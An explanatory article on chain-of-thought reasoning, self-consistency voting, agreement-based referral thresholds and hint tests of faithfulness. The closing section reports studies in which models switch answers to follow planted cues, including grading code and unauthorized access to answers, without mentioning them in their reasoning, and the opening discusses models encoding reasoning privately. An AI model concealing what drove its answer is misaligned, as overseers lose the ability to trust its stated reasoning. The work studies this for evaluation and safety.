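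This shows that a model could use a private code, but not that current models do. For a model trained on human writing, the obvious code is words with their ordinary meanings, and Feng and colleagues' construction works with chains in standard mathematical notation. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. That claim is too broad if it covers every chain, but their argument does show that we can't infer what a step means to the model from the fact that the model needs it. He and colleagues note that their theorems don't require a chain to be faithful or even readable.

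### Serial steps without text

Developers can also increase serial depth inside the model. In a design called recurrent depth, the output of a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses the same layers more than once before it writes a token. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this technique, and explains that 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as 200 separate layers while taking up less memory. A related approach feeds a vector of activations back into the model in place of a written token.

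Either way, the intermediate results remain activations, which a reader of the chain doesn't see. Tasks that used to require a written chain may then no longer need one, because the model can do them in the computation before a single token. He and colleagues point out that with a fixed number of loops the total depth is still constant, so a long enough serial problem will exceed it. If the number of loops could grow with the problem, a model could in principle follow the ball through any number of swaps without writing down any of its positions.

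## Self-consistency, or sampling several chains and voting

A longer chain gives a model more room to compute, but also more places to go wrong, and greedy decoding produces only one chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set out self-consistency as an alternative, in four steps:

1. Prompt the model for a chain of thought, with worked examples or an instruction.
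2. Sample m chains at a temperature above zero, each independently of the others.
3. Extract the final answer from each chain.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both stretches from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Voting can pick out the correct answer because different correct chains all reach it, while mistaken chains tend to scatter across several answers. The method needs no further training, no labeled answers and no second model to check the solutions.

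### What the vote keeps and what it discards

In symbols, the vote returns

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer at the end of chain i, and the sum runs over all m chains. The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if aᵢ equals a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. "Argmax" means the a with the most votes. A working program also needs rules for ties and for chains without a readable answer. In the version described in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026), such chains don't vote, and the user has to fix a rule for ties in advance.

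Wang and colleagues describe the vote as "marginalizing out" the reasoning. To marginalize is to add up probabilities over everything one doesn't need to know. The probability that the model gives answer a is the sum over every chain r that could lead to it:

P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r, a | question)

The chain is a latent variable, meaning that it helps generate the result but does not appear in it. There are too many possible chains to list, so the method samples some of them and counts only their answers.

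Suppose the model's most probable chain has a probability of 20% and ends in 40, while three other chains, at 15% each, end in 25. Greedy decoding may well follow the first chain and answer 40, but the chains that end in 25 have a combined probability of 45%, so the vote favors 25. This is why voting is used with chains of thought. If a model answers directly with a single token, greedy decoding already returns its most probable answer, which a vote can only approximate.

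The vote counts only final answers, so a chain with flawed reasoning counts as much as a sound one. For example, when PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, it generated a chain that correctly answered no but gave population figures that Wang and colleagues found were not exactly right.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sampled chain has a 60% chance of being right. With five samples, the vote is right if at least three chains are:

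10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Five samples therefore raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 68.3%. With 41 samples it is about 90%, and with 101 about 98%.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. Suppose it has a probability of 40%, and six wrong answers have 10% each. A vote over five samples then gives the right answer about 60% of the time, with ties broken at random, and a vote over 40 samples does so about 99% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right 30% of the time.

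If the six wrong answers were combined into one with a probability of 60%, each sample would still be right 40% of the time, but voting over five samples would give the right answer only 31.7% of the time, and more samples would lower that further. The accuracy of single samples is therefore not enough to predict how well voting will do. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?* that one also has to know which answers agree with each other.

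As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, use this to show that the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, which need not be correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, therefore put the limit of voting on a benchmark at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. On the other problems, more samples only reinforce the wrong vote, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) observes.

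How fast the vote converges depends on the gap between the two leading answers. According to theoretical results that *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of that gap, so halving the gap takes about four times as many samples. A modest number is enough for most problems, and Bay and Yearick find that the vote settles within a few dozen samples.

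Temperature affects how quickly the vote converges and which answer it converges on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied temperature on mathematics problems in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but the vote over very many samples became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures also spread the votes more widely, so a vote over few samples may miss the leading answer. The best temperature is therefore lower when fewer samples are drawn.

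### The original experiment

Wang and colleagues tested four models, including two versions of GPT-3, with the same worked examples as Wei and colleagues. They sampled 40 chains per question, repeated this 10 times and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for one greedy chain and then for the vote.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 51.4 → 55.7 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
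| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 57.9 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 79.0 → 81.5 | 73.4 → 79.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 75.3 → 81.6 |

The 17.9-point gain for PaLM on GSM8K was in addition to the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Gains on commonsense questions were mostly smaller. UL2, the smallest model, gained the least on GSM8K. It was right so rarely on that benchmark that the correct answer can rarely have received the most votes.

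Voting also helped on some tasks where a single chain lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with a vote over several chains.

The chains must differ enough for voting to help much. Wang and colleagues generated 40 greedy chains with LaMDA, each from a prompt with the worked examples in a different order. Voting over these raised its GSM8K score from 17.1% to only 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for 40 sampled chains. Generating 40 chains also takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one. Accuracy leveled off quickly in most cases, so they recommended starting with 5 or 10 chains.

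### Weighting the votes

Wang and colleagues tested with PaLM 540B whether a vote works better when chains the model assigns a higher probability count for more. The raw probability of a chain is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token and favors short chains. Normalizing for length corrects for this by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. The table gives accuracy in percent for each way of scoring an answer.

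| Score of an answer | GSM8K | MultiArith | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chains that reach it (plain vote) | 74.4 | 99.3 | 80.7 |
| Sum of their normalized probabilities | 74.1 | 99.3 | 80.7 |
| Sum of their raw probabilities | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Average of their raw probabilities | 56.3 | 90.5 | 74.8 |
| Average of their normalized probabilities | 22.1 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| No vote, one greedy chain | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 |

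Weighting each chain's vote by its normalized probability made almost no difference, because the probabilities were so close that every chain had nearly the same weight. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model was not well calibrated, and so could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. The results of choosing the answer with the highest average probability support this. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 22.1%, far below that of a single greedy chain. An average ignores how many chains reach an answer, so one stray chain with a slightly higher probability can beat thirty that agree. The useful information was in the number of chains that agreed, and researchers have since struggled to improve on a plain count by weighting votes by confidence.

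Agreement, the share of sampled chains that end in the most common answer, also correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain.

### When answers are not easy to count

Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is simple for a number or a multiple-choice letter. For code, developers can run the sampled programs and group those that produce the same output. But two summaries of the same report will almost never match word for word.

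Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replaced vote counting with a second call to the model. They sampled several responses, usually eight, put them into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. For example, if a question asks for a list of names, every response might give a different list, but the model can still pick the one whose names appear most often in the others.

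On mathematics, where both methods work, the results were close. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K with Universal Self-Consistency and 90.4% with an ordinary vote, compared with 85.7% with greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 67.7% of the model's free-text answers truthful with Universal Self-Consistency, compared with 62.1% with greedy decoding.

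The model doesn't count responses reliably in the second call, though. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of responses from 8 to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell, which they attributed to this and to the long prompt. Consistency also may not be the best criterion for free text. When they asked the model to pick the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the chosen summaries overlapped more with those written by people.

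*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared Universal Self-Consistency with a method that groups responses by similarity of meaning and picks from the largest group. With 32 samples, grouping raised a small model's accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended text, grouping gave a clear gain only at 64 samples, and the gain was just 0.24 points on a judge's scale where the best methods scored about 8. The performance of Universal Self-Consistency rose and fell as the number of samples grew.

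Voting can also reduce accuracy when it counts equivalent answers as different. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) used voting to choose each next action in programs that operate websites. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate action to 15.1% with 20. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the program split the vote among actions that meant the same thing but were worded differently.

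### Stopping early

If nine of the first ten samples agree, another thirty are unlikely to change the result. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) therefore check after every sample whether they can stop. They usually compare only the two leading answers. They start by assuming that every split of the votes between these two is equally likely, then update that assumption with the votes so far. They stop sampling once the probability that the leader would stay ahead exceeds 95%.

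Three unanimous samples give a probability of 93.75% under this rule, which is too low to stop. Four give 96.9%, so sampling stops. If one sample disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes. A four-four tie gives 50%, so sampling continues, up to 40 samples on most tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples on average instead of 40, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. Across all models and tasks, the rule cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average.

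Li, Yuan and colleagues use a simpler rule. They draw samples in batches of five, or eight for the harder MATH problems, and stop as soon as every answer in a batch is the same. On GSM8K, GPT-4 needed about 8 samples instead of 40, with no loss of accuracy. On MATH it needed 42 instead of 64, and the much weaker Llama 2 7B needed more than 62. The saving from early stopping thus shrinks to almost nothing as questions get harder for the model.

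*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) aims to reduce the number of samples needed by making them more varied. The model alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program that computes the answer. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence that the answer is correct than agreement between two similar chains, so sampling can stop after as few as two samples.

According to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), the 95% in Aggarwal and colleagues' rule doesn't necessarily limit the chance of stopping on an answer other than the model's most probable one. Stricter rules do limit that chance, but they need more samples. Even then, the model's most probable answer may be wrong, so a hospital that used a stricter rule would know only that further sampling was unlikely to change the dose.

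### What voting adds to reasoning models

Reasoning models make fewer errors for voting to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. One chain scored 98%, three scored 99.2%, and fifteen scored 99.6% while using about 15 times as many tokens as one. With the smaller Flash-Lite model, accuracy peaked at around 10 chains and dipped slightly beyond 15. Loo takes the dip as evidence that voting can harm a strong model. But the Flash-Lite test covered only 250 items, and it used a second model to choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, as the original method does. The dip may be noise, or it may reflect the same weakness that Chen and colleagues saw with 16 responses.

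Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared how much voting helped four reasoning models and four that answered without extended reasoning. Two of the reasoning models were Qwen3 models with thinking on, and two of the others had the same weights with thinking off. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the rest. The benchmark was easy for the reasoning models, which had only about 4 to 5 points left to gain, compared with 10 to 16 for the others. Voting recovered a quarter of the remaining points in both groups, so it still worked for the reasoning models. On four other benchmarks, it recovered 16% of the remaining points for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

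Each correction also takes more tokens than it used to, because each sample is now a long chain. At the 11,400 tokens that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used for an AIME answer at high effort, eight samples would take about 91,000 tokens. The samples can run in parallel, so the user need not wait eight times as long. But parallel chains can't build on each other's results, so voting doesn't add serial depth and won't supply the missing steps when a problem needs more than any single chain contains.

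Users can also put the extra tokens into one longer chain. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reviews studies that compared methods using the same amount of computation. They found that beyond a certain length, one chain does worse than several parallel samples, and that a plain vote often beats more elaborate strategies. However, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems, generating more than thirty billion tokens, and found that no strategy was best in every case.

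Much of the computation used for voting goes to questions where it makes no difference. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated what would happen if a hypothetical oracle chose perfectly which questions to vote on, using two very small models and votes over five samples. The oracle reached between 109% and 174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23% to 30% of the computation. It could do better than always voting because a vote sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. They present these figures as an upper bound. A real system would have to choose the questions without knowing the answers, and the most obvious guide, agreement among the first few samples, can be high when they are all wrong.

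## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Suppose a model samples many chains for the dosing question. In 40% of them it applies the daily maximum and answers 4,000 mg. In 45% it overlooks the maximum and answers 4,200 mg, and the other 15% give various other answers. A single chain is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 40 chains is right about 37% of the time, over 100 chains about 29%, over 400 about 14%, and over 1,000 about 4%. Larger votes also make the wrong answer look more certain, because repeated votes return 4,200 mg nearly every time.

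Agreement in this example is only 45%, so a program could flag the answer as doubtful. But if 90% of the chains overlooked the maximum, agreement would be 90%, and the votes would not distinguish this question from one the model had answered correctly.

### Agreement as a confidence score

Developers use agreement to decide whether the system answers a question itself or refers it to a person. They set a threshold, say 80%, and the system answers only if agreement reaches it. They can measure how well this works by coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers itself, and the error rate among those answers. With a good confidence score, the error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises and coverage shrinks.

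Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 samples to test whether agreement indicates correctness. The 53 participants in a graduate course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and drew 50 answers per question. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy, but only weakly. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering.

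The largest model, GPT-4.1, produced the most consistent answers. Its samples reached 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On the same questions, samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of results, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was similar, at 48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The 48% does not directly apply to self-consistency, because the participants did not prompt GPT-4.1 for a chain of thought in these runs. In a separate comparison with GPT-4.1 mini, prompting for a chain of thought lowered the error rate at 80% agreement from 39% to 28%. Ding did not test reasoning models, and notes that the answer key may be wrong for a few questions.

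Some of the agreement had little to do with the scientific content of the questions. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases. Both models chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. A preference for certain letters can therefore make samples agree on a question the model cannot answer.

Referring a question also helps only if the recipient is more likely to answer it correctly. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement questions from smaller models up to GPT-4.1. The system got at most 36% right, while GPT-4.1 mini alone got 40%.

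### Agreement in meaning

For free-text answers, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured agreement in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question. A language model then judged whether two answers implied each other, given the question, and a program put those that did into the same group. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

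SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version, this is the share of samples with that meaning. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

The method is designed to detect wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, in one sample and KRAS G12D in the next. Llama 2 70B gave a different function each time it was asked what the protein STARD10 does.

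The evaluation used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. But grouping errors can make a correct answer look uncertain. In one case, the method separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year.

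Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, does not guarantee factual answers, because it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example after training on a common misconception. If a model had learned an outdated daily maximum, every sample might use it, and the semantic entropy would be zero. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* makes a stronger claim for the method, describing it as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows".

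### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors separately. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 samples and the greedy answer had the same meaning. They tested how well semantic entropy detected errors by four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On self-consistent errors it was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

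Part of this result follows from the definition, because a method that measures variation can't detect a wrong answer that comes back every time. Some correct answers do vary, so the wrong ones can look more certain than the correct ones, and the score can fall below 0.5. But detectors that don't depend on variation also got worse, including one that asked the model whether its answer was true and a small network trained to recognize errors from the model's activations.

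How often samples agree on a wrong answer matters more for a referral policy. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model may therefore be more accurate, while checking for agreement catches a smaller share of its remaining errors.

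*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found a similar pattern on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The frontier models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 95% of the questions. When they missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option every time. With GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made no correct answer wrong.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many wrong answers pass a consistency threshold. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and reports. They changed each question instead of resampling the same prompt, for instance by reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the results with a threshold of 0.8. The error rates are calculated from the counts.

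| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Answers with consistency below the threshold were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as those above it. Referring them would remove about 10% of cases from the system and cut the error rate on the rest by a third. Yet 60% of all errors were above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 barely helped, reducing the wrong answers that passed from 5.24% of all cases to 5.05%.

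A second model could catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a reading of the second model's activations also improved their trained detector. Zhang and colleagues are less hopeful about frontier models. The two they tested were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. The two findings are compatible, since the 9.6% may also be well above chance. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

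### Hurting most questions while raising the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured how voting changed accuracy on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. It compared the accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64 samples for two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

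Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering it on some questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose that on six of ten questions, the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer more often. On the other four, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. A single sample is then right 36% of the time on average. A vote over very many samples gets the first six questions wrong, a loss of 20 points on each, and the other four right, a gain of 40 points on each, so average accuracy rises to 40%.

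In the experiment, voting lowered accuracy on any single question by at most 47 points, and raised it by 66 or more on a few. Voting lowers accuracy in this way only if some wrong answer is more common than the right one, so a single sample would probably have been wrong anyway. Voting makes that wrong answer nearly certain, so anyone who checks by asking again will almost always get the same one.

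The experiment also tested a policy that accepted the most common of eight answers if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Compared with always voting over 64, this used about a third fewer samples and kept accuracy within 0.2 points. Even where at least 75% of samples agreed, Qwen was right on only 52.5% of questions and Llama on 28.6%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

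The token probabilities at the answer did not help either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still favored the letter it wrote over the next option by odds of at least 780 million to one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* infers that the chain had settled the answer by then, and that the useful variation is in which chain the model writes.

These models were small and did no extended reasoning, and Llama was close to chance from the start. The wrong options in GPQA are also meant to look plausible, which makes agreement on a wrong answer more likely. So the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform on easier questions, although the arithmetic applies to any model.

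### What reasoning does to the errors

The two Qwen3 models that Althoubi ran with thinking on and off, which have 8 and 32 billion weights, also show what reasoning does to errors. Althoubi drew eight samples per question, 74,944 in all with the other four models, and used a collision index to measure how far wrong answers coincide:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a question, and nₐ is how many of them gave the particular wrong answer a. The index is the probability that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. If five chains get the dosing question wrong, four with 4,200 mg and one with 1,050 mg, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. It would be 1 if all five answers were the same and 0 if they were all different.

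The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, first with thinking off and then with it on. A question counts as at risk if fewer than half of its samples are correct. AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

| Benchmark | Collision index | Questions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
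| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21.4% → 15.0% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, five for each model size. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, and those may have been on harder questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

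But reasoning also cut the average share of questions at risk from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancel out, which is why voting recovered the same share of the remaining points on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. Althoubi also checked whether repeated errors made voting less accurate on questions where only a minority of samples were right. The vote still picked the right answer on 9.8% of these questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

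A reasoning model makes fewer errors in total, but when its samples agree on the same wrong answer, a larger share of the remaining errors can pass a referral policy's agreement threshold. The evidence for this is mixed. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, turning thinking on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. Averages across all eight models showed no such drop.

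Althoubi then tested whether giving more confident chains more weight would improve on a plain vote. None of the 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks did significantly better once Althoubi corrected for the number of tests. Before the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weights changed the outcome in only 1.5% of cases, and in those cases the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

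### Regenerating the end of a chain

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, report more success with a different kind of weight. They cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. If both endings gave the same answer, it received a full vote. In the version that saved the most tokens, an answer given by only one ending received an eighth of a vote.

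Self-consistency relies on correct answers recurring more often than wrong ones. Averaged over questions, they did in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four sets of mathematics and science problems, though the gap varied. On olympiad-style science problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its correct answers and 22% of its wrong ones. For Nvidia's Nemotron2-9B, the figures were 45% and 37.5%.

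With the first pair of rates, the method could reverse the vote on the dosing question. The right answer starts with 40% of the chains and keeps 66% of them, which is 26% of the total. The wrong answer starts with 45% and keeps 22% of them, or about 10% of the total. With the second pair, the shares would be 18% and 17%, almost a tie. Iwase and colleagues prove more generally that, for questions with two possible answers, a plain vote over very many samples finds the right answer only if more than half of the chains reach it, while their weighted vote can succeed with a smaller share. The share it needs shrinks as the gap between the rates widens.

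In the experiments, the method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to reach almost all of the accuracy that voting could provide, and 21 times fewer in the best case. These figures include the tokens for the new endings. The method did worse than plain voting with one model on AIME 2025, where a single chain was already right 90% of the time.

This doesn't contradict Althoubi, who used a fixed eight samples and tested weights taken from text the model had already written. Iwase and colleagues generate new text, which provides information missing from the original samples and can even add answers that none of them contained. They also mainly measure how many tokens it takes to reach a given accuracy. The two papers largely agree about the older kind of weight, because several of those signals were often close to useless in Iwase and colleagues' experiments too. However,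 the papers share no models, so nobody has yet compared the methods under the same conditions.

Prefix consistency also does little to catch errors that all the samples share. The comparison of reproduction rates includes only questions with at least one correct and one wrong sample. If every chain leaves out the daily maximum, most new endings will probably leave it out too. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 62% of its wrong answers.

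### What a threshold can promise

An agreement threshold can identify questions where the answer depends on which chains happen to be sampled. If 45% of the chains agreed on 4,200 mg, a hospital that required 80% agreement would send the dosing question to a pharmacist. If 90% agreed, the wrong dose would go out without review. A 95% threshold would catch that error too, but no threshold can catch an error that every chain makes.

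Agreement of 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. Above an agreement threshold of 0.8, GPT-4.1 was right on about half of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, while the newer models tested by Zhang and colleagues were right about 94% of the time on financial questions. The two studies measured agreement differently, but a hospital still can't apply an error rate from one model and subject to another. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of answers against known correct ones before using agreement to filter answers in a new field.

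If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers above the threshold and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, they would have to check about 3,000 and find none. Either result holds only for the same model, prompt and mix of patients. In the dosing example, the daily maximum affects only patients who weigh more than about 67 kg. If the checked cases came mostly from a children's ward, a model that always ignored the maximum could pass with almost no errors. Its samples could then agree fully on too high a dose for every adult above that weight.

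## Testing faithfulness by changing the question

Agreement among samples shows how reliably a model repeats an answer, but not what led to it. To find out whether a chain names the factors that influenced an answer, researchers plant an influence themselves and then look for it in the chain. This is the hint test, and it has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
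3. Keep only the cases where the answer moves to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how many of the chains in those cases mention the cue.

Suppose a model answers the dosing question with 4,000 mg. A tester then adds a line to the prompt: "The ward pharmacist thinks the answer is 4,200 mg." Now the model answers 4,200 mg, with this chain:

> Each dose is 15 × 70 = 1,050 mg. A dose every six hours makes four doses a day, and 4 × 1,050 = 4,200 mg. The answer is 4,200 mg.

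The arithmetic in the stated reasoning is right, but the reasoning doesn't mention the pharmacist. The model applied the daily maximum correctly when the prompt left out the pharmacist's opinion, so the problem is that it changes its answer to agree with staff. Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model had overlooked the maximum, and might make the maximum more prominent in the prompt.

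### Allowing for chance

The result of the test is the verbalization rate:

V = chains that mention the cue / answers that moved to the cue

Some answers would have changed even without the pharmacist's note. If the model overlooks the maximum in 45% of its chains, a second run without the note will often give 4,200 mg too. When the answer changes by chance in a run with the note, the chain can be faithful without mentioning the pharmacist, but the test would count it as a failure.

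With multiple-choice questions, testers can estimate the number of chance moves from the answers that move to options the cue did not suggest. Let k be the number of options, p the share of questions where the answer moves to the cued option, and q the share where it moves to any other option. If chance moves are spread evenly, about q/(k − 2) of the questions move to the cued option by chance. The corrected rate is then

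V′ = V / (1 − q / ((k − 2)p))

Say a hospital tests a model on 200 questions with four options each. The answer changes to the cued option on 60 questions, and the chain of thought mentions the cue in 15 of those 60, so V is 25%. On another 20 questions, the answer changes to one of the two remaining options, an average of 10 per option. So about 10 of the 60 changes to the cued option were probably due to chance, and the corrected rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

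The assumption of an even spread fails when the cue points to the correct answer, because a model that got a question wrong may solve it on its own on the second attempt. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, raises this concern about earlier experiments at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). *CRoS* (2026) largely avoids the problem. Its cues point only to wrong answers, and it uses only questions that the model gets right without a cue. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the suggested answer. The choice of wrong answer still matters. In the dosing question, 2,700 mg would be a better cue than 4,200 mg, because 4,200 mg is the model's most common mistake.

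### From early chatbots to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often chose the option in that position, and their chains never mentioned the order. When the bias favored a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed chains supporting it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

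Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. There were six types of cue:

- an opinion from a user or an expert
- an answer the model had supposedly given before
- a visual pattern that marked one option
- invented metadata containing the answer
- grading code that revealed the answer
- a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer

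When a cue changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the cue 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time, averaged over the six types of cue. For the group of cues that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

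Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results, expecting that a model that relied more on its chain would also report more in it. The verbalization rate first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but then leveled off at 28% and 20% respectively, even with much more training.

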